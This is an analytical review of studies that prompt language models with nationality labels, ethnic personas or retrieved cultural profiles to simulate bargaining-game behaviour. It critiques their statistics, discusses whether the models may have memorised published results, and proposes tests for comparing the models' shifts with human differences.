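
| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Norms in the text | The shift appears in all four translations and in several models, matches a human difference, and overlaps with the effect of the label |
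| Translation | Offers differ as much between two Hindi versions as between Hindi and English |
| Weaker competence | The shift comes with wrong answers and unusable replies, and disappears in models that understand the rules equally well in both languages |
| Reasoning in English | The gap between the languages is larger when the model reasons in the language of the prompt |

Existing bargaining studies took some of these steps. Sinha and colleagues reworded their language instruction but left the rules in English, so a mistranslated rule can't explain their Punjabi results. Eom and Khandwekar had a fluent speaker check their Korean translation. Hakimov and colleagues recorded which language the models reasoned in but didn't hold it constant.

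None of the three studies appears to have compared independent translations, reported the results of comprehension questions for each language, or varied language and nationality label independently. A second and third translation would be a simple first check for the Korean study, because a translator could easily make the buyer's target price sound more or less strict.

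## Telling the model that a player has a nationality

A nationality label avoids most translation problems, because the whole prompt can stay in English. But there is very little direct evidence of how such a label affects offers. A limited search found no study that assigns nationalities to players in the ultimatum game, the dictator game or haggling and compares the offers with the same model's default, though such studies may exist. The closest experiments vary surnames, ethnic groups or personality traits, or give every player the same nationality.

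### Whose nationality the prompt gives

The cue can describe the model's own player or the other player. It can also be a surname, which only implies where someone comes from.

| Cue | Example | What a change in the offer would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Own nationality | You are a Japanese student. | Imitation: how the model plays a Japanese student |
| Partner's nationality | The other player is a Japanese student. | Discrimination: whether the model treats Japanese partners differently |
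| Surname | The other player is Ms. Tanaka. | Association: what the model links with the name |

Testing whether a model imitates Japanese players requires comparing its offers with what Japanese people offer, while testing whether it discriminates requires comparing them with what people offer to Japanese partners. These two benchmarks can differ a lot. In the dictator games that Lange and colleagues ran in Hamburg and Cairo, the giver's nationality mattered much more than the recipient's. A model that reproduced their results would give about 11 more tokens out of 100 when playing as an Egyptian than as a German, but the partner's nationality would hardly change what it gave.

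A label for one player can also affect what the model infers about the other. A model told that it is a Japanese student may infer that its partner is Japanese too. Some prompts explicitly change both identities. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), which uses long descriptions of societies instead of labels, calls the other player a "tribe member" whenever it gives the model such a description.

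Researchers can separate the two effects by varying both identities. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) applies this idea to political parties in the dictator game. It measures favouritism as the average gift to a supporter of the same party minus the average gift to a supporter of the rival party. Several human experiments have found that people give more to their own side. The same measure would work for nationality, as these invented offers show:

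| Proposer | Offer to a Japanese responder | Offer to an American responder |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 46% | 40% |
| American | 44% | 50% |

Proposers labelled Japanese offer 43% on average, and those labelled American offer 47%. Proposers of both nationalities favor compatriots, offering them 48% on average and foreigners 42%. A study that compared only responders would miss this discrimination, because Japanese and American responders both receive 45% on average.

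### Surnames and ethnic labels

In their experiment with players' names, Aher and colleagues combined the titles Mr. and Ms. with 500 surnames from US census data, 100 from each of five racial groups. They paired every surname with one from each group. They wrote the prompts in the third person, asking, for example, whether Ms. Huang would accept $4 out of $10 from Mr. Wagner. The model decided only for responders, so the experiment did not measure offers.

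This design could have shown whether a surname's origin affects acceptance, but the main results compare only the titles. Men accepted $2 offers from women about 40 percentage points more often than women accepted them from men. Acceptance rates were similar for pairs of two men and pairs of two women. If those two rates were equal, the responder's gender and the proposer's gender contributed equally to the gap, with a male responder and a female proposer each raising acceptance by 20 percentage points on average.

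Even a clear surname effect would be hard to interpret as a nationality effect. The surnames came from a US census and the players divided dollars, so Ms. Huang could easily be American. Names are also associated with age, class and famous people, and a study with one or two names per country could not separate the effects of these associations from that of nationality.

Wang and colleagues used explicit ethnic labels, such as "I want you to act as an Asian decision maker." They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B 14 personas, one at a time. Eight were demographic, covering gender, age, education and two ethnic groups ("Asian" and "African American"), and six were occupations. Each model gave 100 valid answers per persona in five roles, including dictator, proposer and responder. The researchers compared these with the same model's answers without a persona, making 280 comparisons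 in total.

After correction for multiple testing, 36% of the comparisons were significant. The share was 48% for occupations and 26% for demographic labels, but the occupation prompts also listed the job's tasks, so they contained far more text than a label such as "Asian". The paper doesn't report a separate figure for ethnicity in its text. About 42 of the 160 demographic comparisons were significant, and 40 of the 160 involved the two ethnic labels, so the 26% is compatible with almost any effect of ethnicity.

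The number of significant results is also a poor guide to how large the effects are. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in the dictator game in all 100 runs without a persona. Because those answers didn't vary, a persona that reliably lowered the gift by just $1 would produce a significant difference. Neither ethnic label is a nationality, since "Asian" covers people from dozens of countries and "African American" describes a group within the United States.

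Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which giving a model a male identity and giving it a female identity could move its answers in the same direction, compared with giving it neither. A nationality study therefore needs at least two labels. Suppose a model offers 50% by default, 44% as a Japanese student and 45% as an American student. The Japanese label lowers the offer by 6 points, but the American label lowers it by 5, which a study with only the Japanese label would miss.

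### Japanese students in a prisoner's dilemma

One experiment did assign a nationality, though in a different game. In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) tried to reproduce a Japanese study by Yamagishi and colleagues, in which 162 university students played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without feedback. In each round, a player could keep 100, 200 or 400 yen (defect) or send it to the other player, who would receive double (cooperate). The students cooperated less often as the stakes rose.

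Polachek and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in English, to imagine being a Japanese college student. They queried each model 400 times, and each query included one game at each stake. None of the models reproduced the students' pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo sent the money in 53% of games at 100 yen and 64% at 400 yen, and Gemini's rate rose from 57% to 65%. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 sent it in fewer than 10% of games at every stake, well below the students' rates.

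The order of the games affected three of the models more than the stakes did. GPT-3.5 Turbo sent its money in 75% to 85% of first games but only 20% to 30% of third games, whichever stake came first. Wording also mattered, as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 never sent the money when a second version of the instructions kept the label and payoffs but called the options Strategy A and Strategy B.

The label didn't make the models play like the Japanese students, but these results don't show what effect it did have, because every prompt included it. Even a model that matched the students wouldn't have shown a specifically Japanese pattern, because two studies of the British television show *Golden Balls*, which ends in a similar game, also found less cooperation at higher stakes. A proper test would need a game that Japanese and other people play differently, and prompts with and without the label.

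A currency could also suggest a nationality, so a nationality study should keep the currency fixed. In the later experiment by Polachek and colleagues, for example, the stakes were in rupees, which could suggest India even though the prompts gave the player no nationality.

### How a label can exaggerate

The clearest evidence that a persona can exaggerate a human difference comes from a study of a personality trait, selfishness. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models play an ultimatum game for €40 at five levels of selfishness. The proposer could offer either half or 20%. The level 1 prompt described someone who puts fairness and cooperation ahead of personal gain, and the level 5 prompt described someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests. They compared the models' answers with those of 4,166 people in Germany who had completed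 a questionnaire measuring the same trait.

| | Equal offers, least selfish | Equal offers, most selfish | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 91% | 17% | 74 points |
| People | 90% | 34% | 56 points |

The models' drop was about a third larger. All 17 models became less fair as the level rose. Some barely changed, while others switched from always making the fair offer at low levels to always making the selfish one at high levels. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 switched even more sharply.

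How much this exaggerates the human trait depends on whether the prompt levels match the human groups. The most selfish group was the people with the highest questionnaire scores, few of whom would describe themselves as ruthless. If the level 5 prompt describes someone more extreme than the average member of that group, the models should respond more strongly, and part of the extra drop would come from the description.

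As responders, the models accepted an offer of 20% in 69% of cases at level 1, 92% at level 3 and 75% at level 5. Ferraz and colleagues describe the human result inconsistently, but their figures show that acceptance fell by 76 points from the least to the most selfish people. The persona therefore exaggerated the human pattern for proposers but did not reproduce it for responders.

Nobody appears to have tested whether nationality labels exaggerate offers in the same way, but there are two reasons to suspect they do. One is that the label is often the only thing the prompt reveals about the player, whereas a real Japanese student's offer also depends on her family ties, whether she is short of money and whether she is in a hurry. The other is the training text. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model given a persona responds more like an outsider describing the group than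 like a member of it. Authors seldom state their own identity, so a nationality usually appears in text when someone else mentions it, perhaps because it seemed relevant to the story.

Labels can also exaggerate a difference by removing the variety within each group. In the small-scale societies that Henrich and colleagues studied, a proposer's group explained only about 12% of the variance in offers. If a model offers 40% every time as a Japanese student and 50% every time as an American, nationality explains all of the variance. This would be unrealistic even if 40% and 50% were the correct averages.

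### Why some personas barely matter

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and found that personas had only a limited effect in their version of the dictator game. Ferraz and colleagues found a large effect, but the two results may be compatible. The prompts used by Ferraz and colleagues stated how much the player cares about fairness and personal gain, which nearly specifies the offer. A persona that states only who the player is leaves the model to infer what such a person would do.

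How far a label moves the average offer also depends on how strongly the model already favours one offer. Suppose a model offers either half or 30%, and a label divides the odds of offering half by four. A model that would otherwise offer half 99% of the time still does so 96% of the time, and its average offer falls by less than a point. If it would otherwise offer half 60% of the time, it now does so only 27% of the time, and its average offer falls from 42% to about 35%. Most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested favoured offers near half, so a label could have influenced them without moving their offers much.

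The form of the question may also explain why two experiments appear to disagree about responders. Wang and colleagues found that personas affected responders more than players in any other role did, with 52% of comparisons significant, while Ferraz and colleagues found that personas affected responders less than proposers. But Wang and colleagues asked for the smallest acceptable amount out of $100, and Ferraz and colleagues asked for a yes or no to a single offer of 20%. If a persona raised a model's minimum from $1 to $10, the model would still accept 20%, so only the first question would reveal the change.

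### Language compared with an explicit label

Surveys of values allow a direct comparison between using a label and changing the language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) asked models survey questions in different languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. The instruction brought the answers closer to those of people in the country concerned than changing the language did. Combining the two worked no better than giving the instruction in English.

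*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers with those of Chinese and American participants on the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral values. The models' answers were generally closer to the Americans'. Prompting the models in Chinese or telling them that they were from China reduced this tendency. On the moral questionnaire, a nationality label moved a model's answers towards those of real participants more easily when it named the model's own country of origin, such as China for a Chinese model, whereas on the World Values Survey, labels worked better for the other country. If the effect of a label depends on which survey researchers use, there is little reason to expect a particular effect in a bargaining game.

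Labels also change models' answers about countries. In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (2024), the 20 countries that appeared most often in answers without a nationality label were all Western or Asian. With labels, Latin American and African countries joined the list. On average, a label reversed the order of about one in five pairs of countries compared with GPT-4o's ranking without one. The labels clearly had an effect, but naming countries doesn't require a player to give away money, as making an offer does.

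Survey answers may be easier for a model to imitate than offers. Aher and colleagues point out that training text contains many statements linking demographic groups to political opinions, and that people's actions sometimes contradict their answers. Text about what Japanese people value is easy to find, but text about how much Japanese students offer a stranger out of 1,000 yen appears mostly in research papers. A model that has learned the values would still have to convert them into an offer. Values are an unreliable guide to offers even among people. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that national scores for individualism did not predict ultimatum offers.

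The experiment by Ferraz and colleagues shows that a model's words and choices can diverge. The models justified each decision in writing, and as the prompts became more selfish, the share of justifications that mentioned fairness fell from 89% to 9%. The responders' justifications followed this trend, but their acceptance rates did not. Anyone relying on a survey would have seen the change in language and been misled about how the models would respond to a low offer.

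## Giving the model a description of a small-scale society

A cultural profile tells the model much more about a player than a nationality label does, so it leaves less to guess. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja gave ChatGPT 3.5 written profiles of six small-scale societies and had it play the ultimatum and dictator games as a member of each. They call these simulated players "synthetic cultural agents". Field researchers had already run the ultimatum game with five of the societies: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane, Aché and Orma. Nobody appears to have run either game with the sixth, the Yanomami of the Venezuelan and Brazilian Amazon. The agents' answers differed between societies, but mostly not in the way the real societies' offers do.

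The paper has two versions, which use the same model and report the same results. The first, *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, appeared in January 2025. The second, for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference, makes more cautious claims about what the results prove.

### From a web search to a player

The process starts with a Google search for a question such as "What characterizes the Hadza tribe?" A program downloads the pages and cuts them into passages of 2,000 words, each overlapping the next by 200. It converts each passage and the request for a profile into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the ten passages that best match the request. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, because the model writes from retrieved text instead of using only what it learned in training.

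A model instructed to use only the passages then turns them into a profile that covers lifestyle, economy, politics, values, kinship and social organisation. In the published code, this model is GPT-4 and the profile can't exceed 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words. Ten passages can total 20,000 words, so the profile may be only about 2% as long as the text it summarises. According to the paper, Claude 3 Opus wrote better profiles than GPT-4o, so it is unclear which model wrote the ones used in the games.

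González Bonorino and colleagues tried two simpler methods before using retrieval. A model writing the profile from memory sometimes invented facts. An automated search tool that did the whole job produced short profiles, and nobody could tell where the information came from. With retrieval, the sources are visible, and for the Hadza they include Wikipedia, National Geographic, a Nature Conservancy page, a radio story about gut bacteria and a blog post that calls the Hadza way of life depression-proof. The researchers concede that outsiders, mostly WEIRD ones, wrote nearly all of this material, and they suggest using songs and stories collected by ethnographers instead.

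The researchers put the finished profile in the system prompt of ChatGPT 3.5, with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe. They chose this model because it was cheap and fast. They also tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as players and saw no significant gains in reasoning or coherence, but they give no game results for either model.

Each game has a stake of $10, which the prompt describes as a day's wage. The researchers asked the agents to answer yes or no to each of 11 splits, from $0 to $10 for the other player, rather than to name an offer. They repeated each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. With six societies and three roles (dictator, proposer and responder), this produced 19,800 answers. They also ran ChatGPT without a profile, as a stand-in for WEIRD people.

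The agents had to explain every answer, and González Bonorino and colleagues use the explanations to check that the model understood the game. The arithmetic in their examples is correct. But the prompt asks for the answer before the explanation, so the model had already chosen when it began to explain. The explanations can reveal a misunderstanding, but they are weak evidence of what produced the choice.

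### Dictators who refuse almost everything

In the dictator game, the agents rejected 97% of all splits. The table shows how often they accepted, next to the average gifts recorded in the field.

| Society | Average gift in the field | Yes to giving $0 (of 100) | Yes to giving $5 (of 100) | Yes to any split (of 1,100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 20% | 7 | 2 | 36 |
| Orma | 31% | 11 | 4 | 35 |
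| Tsimane | 32% | 21 | 3 | 46 |
| Machiguenga | not played | 20 | 4 | 44 |
| Aché | not played | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Yanomami | not played | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The societies differed significantly in how often they approved of giving nothing (χ² = 38.3 with 5 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). They also differed across all the splits together in a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the groups' yes answers while holding the size of the split fixed (M² = 27.5, p < 0.001).

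González Bonorino and colleagues think these answers reflect what anthropologists have found about the societies. The Machiguenga and Tsimane farm and cooperate mainly within the family, and about 20% of the time their agents agreed to give nothing. The Aché share meat across the whole camp, and their agent agreed only 3% of the time. The pattern makes sense, but the Yanomami also farm, and their agent agreed only once.

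Among the three societies with field data, Hadza players gave the least and Tsimane players the most. If agreeing to give nothing is a sign of selfishness, the agents showed the reverse order, with the Hadza agent the least selfish and the Tsimane agent the most. The agents may therefore reflect what people write about these societies better than how their members divide money.

The researchers also correctly point out that none of the agents was purely selfish, since a selfish dictator would approve of giving nothing every time. But a program that always answered "No" would pass the same test, and these agents came close to doing that.

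The wording of the prompt may explain the refusals. In an ordinary dictator game, the player names an amount to give. Here, an experimenter proposes that the player give "at most" a certain amount, and the player accepts or refuses. The prompt doesn't specify what happens after a refusal. An agent that refuses to give $5 might want to give more, or less, or might object to the experimenter's suggestion.

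### Proposers who approve of giving more than half

The ultimatum prompt is clearer. It explains what happens if the responder accepts or rejects the offer and asks, for example, "would you offer $3 out of $10?" The agents answered yes to this prompt much more often, and their answers again differed significantly between societies (M² = 60.8, p < 0.001).

In the field, each proposer chose a single offer, whereas an agent could approve several. The Hadza agent approved offering $3 in 32 of 100 runs, $5 in 40 and $6 in 65, but these figures don't show which amount it would choose if it had to name one. One rough way to compare agents with field proposers is to take the split that an agent approved most often. Another is to average all the splits, weighting each by its number of yes answers. The last column of the table does this with the published counts.

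| Society | Average offer in the field | Split approved most often | Weighted average of approved splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 60% | 55% |
| Orma | 44% | 60% | 58% |
| Tsimane | 37% | 60% and 70% | 56% |
| Hadza | 33% | 60% | 55% |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 60% | 57% |
| Yanomami | not played | 50% and 60% | 46% |

The five agents with a human counterpart are almost indistinguishable on either measure. Their weighted averages span about 4 percentage points, whereas the real Aché and Machiguenga differ by 22 points. The Machiguenga agent differs most from the people it represents. They made the lowest offers of the five groups, but the agent approved of offering $6 in 75 of 100 runs, more than any other agent.

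González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the offers approved most often were higher than those people in these societies make. ChatGPT also favoured 60% without a profile, so the profiles seem not to have changed this preference. They mainly changed how often the agent said yes, which ranged from 73 times in 1,100 for the Yanomami to 330 for the Machiguenga. The significance test detects this difference, which has no obvious counterpart in a human experiment.

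The researchers' summary of the field data probably contains a mistake. It lists the Orma as offering about 31% in the ultimatum game and giving 40% to 50% in the dictator game, but Henrich and colleagues reported 44% and 31%, so the two entries may have been swapped. Correcting this brings the agents' behavior slightly closer to the field data, because the Orma agent leaned towards larger offers than the others did.

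The p-values for the three Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel tests correspond to one degree of freedom. A comparison of six groups needs five, though the reported statistics would still be significant. More importantly, each society had only one profile, so the tests show only that six texts led to different answers. Two profiles of the same society, built from different web pages, might lead to answers that differ just as much. Writing ten profiles per society and comparing the variation in answers within and between societies would settle this.

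### Responders who turn down half

The responders' behavior is the best evidence for the method. In the field, the Hadza stood out for rejecting low offers, and the Hadza agent rejected them most often of the five agents with a human counterpart.

| Society | Offers of 20% or less rejected in the field | Agent: offers of 10% to 30% rejected | Agent: equal splits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 9 of 21 | 77% | 17% |
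| Aché | 0 of 2 | 73% | 39% |
| Orma | none made | 72% | 46% |
| Tsimane | 0 of 5 | 68% | 41% |
| Machiguenga | 1 of 10 | 54% | 43% |
| Yanomami | not played | 91% | 63% |

The agents differed significantly on low offers (χ² = 36.4 with 5 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001) and across all offers (M² = 27.7, p < 0.001). According to the paper's text, the Hadza agent rejected low offers significantly more often than the Tsimane and Machiguenga agents did. The appendix supports this for the Machiguenga but not for the Tsimane, where p = 0.21 before any correction for multiple comparisons.

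However, that test understates the evidence for a difference, because the researchers averaged the answers for the three low offers and treated the result as 100 answers per society, when they had 300. Across all 300, the Hadza agent accepted 23% and the Tsimane agent 32%, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 before correction. So the two prompts probably lead to different rejection rates, though the gap of 8 points is small compared with the one in the field, where the Tsimane rejected nothing.

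All the agents rejected offers far more often than people do. González Bonorino and colleagues accept that this may be a limitation of the method, but they also suggest that the societies may have changed since the field experiments, which are decades old. Profiles built from current web pages might describe societies that are now more involved in markets and behave more like WEIRD people. If so, the agents should resemble Western students, who reject an offer of 20% about half the time. Every agent rejected that offer more often, from 58% for the Machiguenga to 92% for the Yanomami. Growing markets also can't explain why the agents often turned down an equal split, or even the entire $10 in 17% to 62% of runs.

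ChatGPT without a profile behaved even more strangely. It rejected almost every offer of half or less, and as dictator it never agreed to give nothing, the most common choice among students. The researchers justify using it as the WEIRD benchmark partly by citing *Which Humans?* (2023), which found that models perform cognitive tasks most like people from WEIRD societies. But that finding concerns psychological tests, and in this experiment plain ChatGPT didn't play like WEIRD people. A difference between the Hadza agent and plain ChatGPT therefore doesn't measure the difference between the Hadza and Americans.

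The comparison also changes more than the profile. The prompt without a profile calls the model an assistant and doesn't describe the other person as a tribe member. A fairer baseline would be a profile of the same length about another group, such as the Los Angeles students whom Henrich compared with the Machiguenga.

### Repeating a norm from the profile

An agent can look culturally accurate because its profile specified how to behave. The paper's overview describes the Hadza as having "strong sharing ethics", and web pages about them tend to stress equality. The Hadza agent accepted 83 of 100 equal splits but only 54 offers of $6. In one published explanation, the agent rejected $6 because taking more than the proposer would conflict with egalitarian values. Another gives much the same reason why a Hadza proposer would not offer $6.

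This is close to repeating the profile. It could still be useful if people followed the norms that others describe them as having, but the Hadza show why they might not. They share meat under pressure, and their offers in both games were low. An agent that assumes they share willingly will be too generous, as the simulated Hadza proposer was.

A stated norm doesn't determine the answer. The Tsimane agent refused to offer $6 and then cited cooperation and community well-being, although the same values could easily have justified offering it. The explanations contain many cultural terms, which the researchers take as a sign that the profile influences the model's choice of words. It probably does, but the same terms can accompany either answer.

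Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, asked models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate for Western societies and stereotyped the values of non-Western ones, especially in the Middle East. The study didn't include small-scale societies or give the models profiles. A profile could correct a stereotype by supplying facts, or reinforce it if the web pages contain the same stereotype.

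Researchers could test whether the Hadza agent is only repeating its profile by deleting every sentence about sharing, fairness and generosity while keeping the facts about food, settlement size, trade and kinship. If the agent then stopped favouring equal splits, the deleted sentences had produced the effect. Researchers could also add a false norm, for example that the Hadza admire people who keep what they earn, and see whether the agent followed it. If it did, its offers would not be evidence of which norms the Hadza actually hold.

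### Predictions for the Yanomami

González Bonorino and colleagues argue that the method is most useful where no field data exist. Experiments in remote communities are expensive and intrusive, and researchers could first run a simulated pilot to generate hypotheses or find confusing instructions. They say the method should complement research with people, not replace it.

Their example is the Yanomami agent. They describe it as the closest to a selfish player when it was dictator or proposer, and note that it rejected many offers as responder. The first part of this description doesn't fit the answers. As dictator, the agent approved only 4 splits in 1,100 runs, refusing nearly all of them whoever stood to gain. It approved giving nothing only once, while a selfish player would approve it every time.

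In the later version of the paper, the researchers speculate that the Yanomami might prefer to avoid dividing money with someone anonymous because exchange among them creates lasting ties and obligations. This resembles the explanation of why people in New Guinea turned down generous offers, and it may be right. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the answers, and the ambiguous wording of the dictator prompt is a simpler explanation for why all six agents refused.

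The dictator answers are hard to turn into a hypothesis that fieldwork could test, because a real dictator has to name an amount and the agent's answers don't indicate what a Yanomami dictator would name. The responder results are more specific, implying that Yanomami responders would reject more than half of all equal splits. That would be remarkable, since even the Gnau, who rejected an unusually large share of offers, turned down only 10 of 25.

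The case for using a model to pilot a questionnaire is stronger than the case for using it to predict how people will answer. If the model answers "No" to 97% of the questions in a draft, including those about both very generous and very selfish splits, a researcher should suspect the questionnaire and rewrite it before travelling.

### Could the model already know the results?

Leakage here means that the answers being tested reach the model beforehand. The field results for five of these societies are among the best known in experimental economics, and they could reach an agent in several ways. A retrieved web page might mention them. The model that writes the profile might add them from its training data, despite its instructions. Or ChatGPT 3.5 might identify the Hadza from the profile and use what its training data contains about their play in the ultimatum game.

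In the later version of the paper, González Bonorino and colleagues say that their validation does not meet a standard proposed for this kind of research by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan. The standard requires that the data used to validate a model not be in its training text. They now claim only a proof of concept, whereas in the first version they had said that the match with human studies validated the potential of language models in behavioural research.

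They reply that even if a model is "regurgitating" what it has read, this is an important finding, provided that it makes the agent more representative of the people it stands for. Their main point is that language encodes cultural information and that a suitable prompt can extract it.

This defence is reasonable for societies that researchers have already studied. Someone who wants a rough simulation of Hadza players may not care whether it comes from ethnography or from a table of results. The defence fails for the Yanomami, because there are no results to repeat. Success with the Hadza is a reason to trust the Yanomami agent only if the model worked out the Hadza's behaviour from their way of life, and leakage would be a reason to doubt that it did.

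The proposer agents matched the human results poorly, which suggests that leakage had little effect on them. A model that had memorised the Machiguenga results would be unlikely to favour offering 60%. Leakage is more plausible for the Hadza responder, because that agent does resemble the people. It would also be a greater concern with newer models, which may have memorised more of the literature and could match the human results more closely for that reason.

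### How to check for leakage

The easiest check is to search the retrieved pages and the profiles for game results, using words such as "ultimatum", "dictator", "offer" and "experiment", then delete any passages that report them and run the games again. If the answers changed, they had been coming from the retrieved text, but unchanged answers could still come from the model's training data.

To test whether the model relies on memorized information about a society, researchers could disguise it. They would replace "Hadza" with an invented name and remove identifying details, such as Tanzania, while keeping the hunting, the small camps and the sharing of meat. In a separate conversation, they would ask the model which real society the profile describes. The disguise works only if the model can't identify the society, which may be difficult to achieve for a people as widely described as the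 Hadza. If researchers removed too much, the agent's behavior might change because the profile had lost relevant information.

Swapping names between profiles separates the effect of the name from the effect of the description. The Hadza agent rejected 77% of low offers and the Machiguenga agent 54%, a gap of 23 points. The two mixed cells below show invented rejection rates for agents given one society's name and the other's profile.

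| | Description of the Hadza | Description of the Machiguenga |
|---|---|---|
| Named Hadza | 77% | 72% |
| Named Machiguenga | 60% | 54% |

Changing the name moves the rejection rate by 17 or 18 points, while changing the description moves it by only 5 or 6. In this example, most of the gap comes from what the model associates with the names, and the retrieved profile adds little. Those associations could come from memorised game results or from reading about the Hadza's way of life. A further swap could help distinguish the two by using societies that appear often in ethnographic writing but have never played the games. If names mattered only for societies with published game results, memorisation would be the more likely explanation.

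The most convincing test uses field data that the model can't have seen. González Bonorino and colleagues recommend building a profile of a society that has never played the games, recording the agent's answers, and only then running the experiment with people. The prediction should include the full distribution of individual offers and a rejection rate for each offer, and it should be fixed before fieldwork begins. It should also be compared with a simple alternative, such as the average of all the small-scale societies studied so far, since an agent that predicts no better than that average adds nothing.

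A cheaper version would use existing experiments whose results are unpublished or appeared after the model's training data ended. Older models would be more useful here because more studies have come out since their training. The web search would need the same cut-off date, or it could retrieve the results that the test is meant to hide.

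## Comparing model shifts with human differences

The simulated Hadza rejected low offers more often than the other agents with human counterparts, as the real Hadza did, but their offers did not resemble those of the real Hadza. A researcher who claims that a model "reproduces" a cultural difference therefore needs to specify whether this means matching the direction of the difference, the order of the societies, the size of the gaps or the spread of answers within each society.

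### Four tests

In these formulas, h is the average human offer in a society and m is the model's average offer when the prompt cues that society. The tests are listed roughly from least to most strict.

| Test | What to calculate | A match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | h(A) − h(B) and m(A) − m(B), for societies A and B | Same sign |
| Order | ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n³ − n), where d is the difference between a society's human and model ranks, and n is the number of societies | ρ = 1 |
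| Size | b = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / Σ(h − h̄)², where h̄ and m̄ are averages over the societies | b = 1 |
| Spread | Standard deviation of the model's offers ÷ standard deviation of human offers, within each society | 1 in every society |

The order test uses Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The size test uses the slope, b, of a line fitted through the averages. A slope below 1 means the model understates the differences between societies. At b = 0.5, for example, two societies that differ by 20 points in the field differ by only 10 in the model. A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates the differences. With two groups, b is the model's gap divided by the human gap. In the selfishness experiment by Ferraz and colleagues, equal offers fell by 74 points among the models and 56 among people, so b was about 1.3.

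A model can have a slope of 1 and still match people poorly, for example by offering 20 points more than they do in every society. The slope equals the correlation between the model's averages and the human averages, multiplied by the model's standard deviation divided by the human one. A slope of 0.5 can therefore mean that the model's averages correlate perfectly with the human ones but vary half as much, or that they vary just as much but have a correlation of only 0.5.

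The published answers in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* are enough to run three of these tests for proposers. The agents approved or refused each split instead of naming an offer, so the table again uses the average of the splits they approved. Rank 1 is the lowest.

| Society | Human average | Rank | Agent's average | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 5 | 55.3% | 2 | 9 |
| Orma | 44% | 4 | 58.4% | 5 | 1 |
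| Tsimane | 37% | 3 | 56.4% | 3 | 0 |
| Hadza | 33% | 2 | 54.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 1 | 56.6% | 4 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. The agents ordered five of the ten pairs of societies correctly, the number expected from guessing. The slope is 0.03, so the 22-point gap between the Aché and the Machiguenga would shrink to less than one point.

The responder agents matched the human differences better. Real Hadza players rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less and real Machiguenga players rejected 10%, a gap of 33 points. Facing offers of 10% and 20%, the Hadza agent rejected 87% and the Machiguenga agent 54%, also a gap of 33 points. But the human figure for the Machiguenga is based on ten offers. The Tsimane rejected none of five low offers, while their agent rejected about 75%. Including them lowers the slope of agent rejection rates against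 human rejection rates from 1 to about 0.5.

### A gap of 5.4 points

When studies use different stakes or scales, researchers often divide the gap between two averages by a typical standard deviation. Sinha and colleagues found that first offers in Punjabi were 5.4 points lower than in English, with standard deviations of 15.4 and 11.3 points. The standardized difference is

5.4 / √((15.4² + 11.3²) / 2) = 5.4 / 13.5 = 0.40

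If the offers followed bell curves, a random Punjabi offer would be lower than a random English one about 61% of the time.

The Machiguenga offered 26% and Henrich's Los Angeles students 48%. That gap of 22 points is about four times as large. It is also larger in standardized terms. Offers range from 0% to 100%, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 50 points and the standardized gap must be at least 0.44. With a more realistic standard deviation of 15 points, the standardized gap would be about 1.5.

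This comparison gives only a sense of scale. The Machiguenga and the students differed in far more than language, and they played a one-shot game, while the models could keep bargaining after the first offer. Nobody appears to have run the models' game with Punjabi and English speakers, so the 5.4-point difference could be larger or smaller than the difference between those speakers, or in the opposite direction. Sinha and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about how people negotiate.

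A lower temperature could also shrink the models' standard deviations and raise the standardized difference without changing either average, so comparing percentage points is safer for the size test. When the instruction was in the language's own script, the standardized difference was only 0.12.

### Counting societies instead of answers

With only five societies, a model can closely match the human order by chance. If the cues had nothing to do with the human averages, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely. One matches the human order and one reverses it, so a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 1.7%. Swapping two neighbouring societies lowers ρ to 0.9. Four orders have a ρ of 0.9 and four have −0.9, which raises the p-value to 10/120, or 8.3%. Only a perfect match is therefore significant at the 5% level. With four societies, even a perfect match isn't significant,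 because its p-value is 2/24, or 8.3%. With six, a ρ of 0.89 is enough.

A direction test on two societies is even weaker, because a model with no relevant information would pass it half the time by chance. The Hadza agent likewise had a one-in-five chance of rejecting the most low offers.

Running each prompt more often does little to improve an estimate of a human population. Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) point out in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* that a more precise estimate requires a larger human sample. Collecting a thousand answers instead of ten from a model told that it is Hadza adds no Hadza people to the sample.

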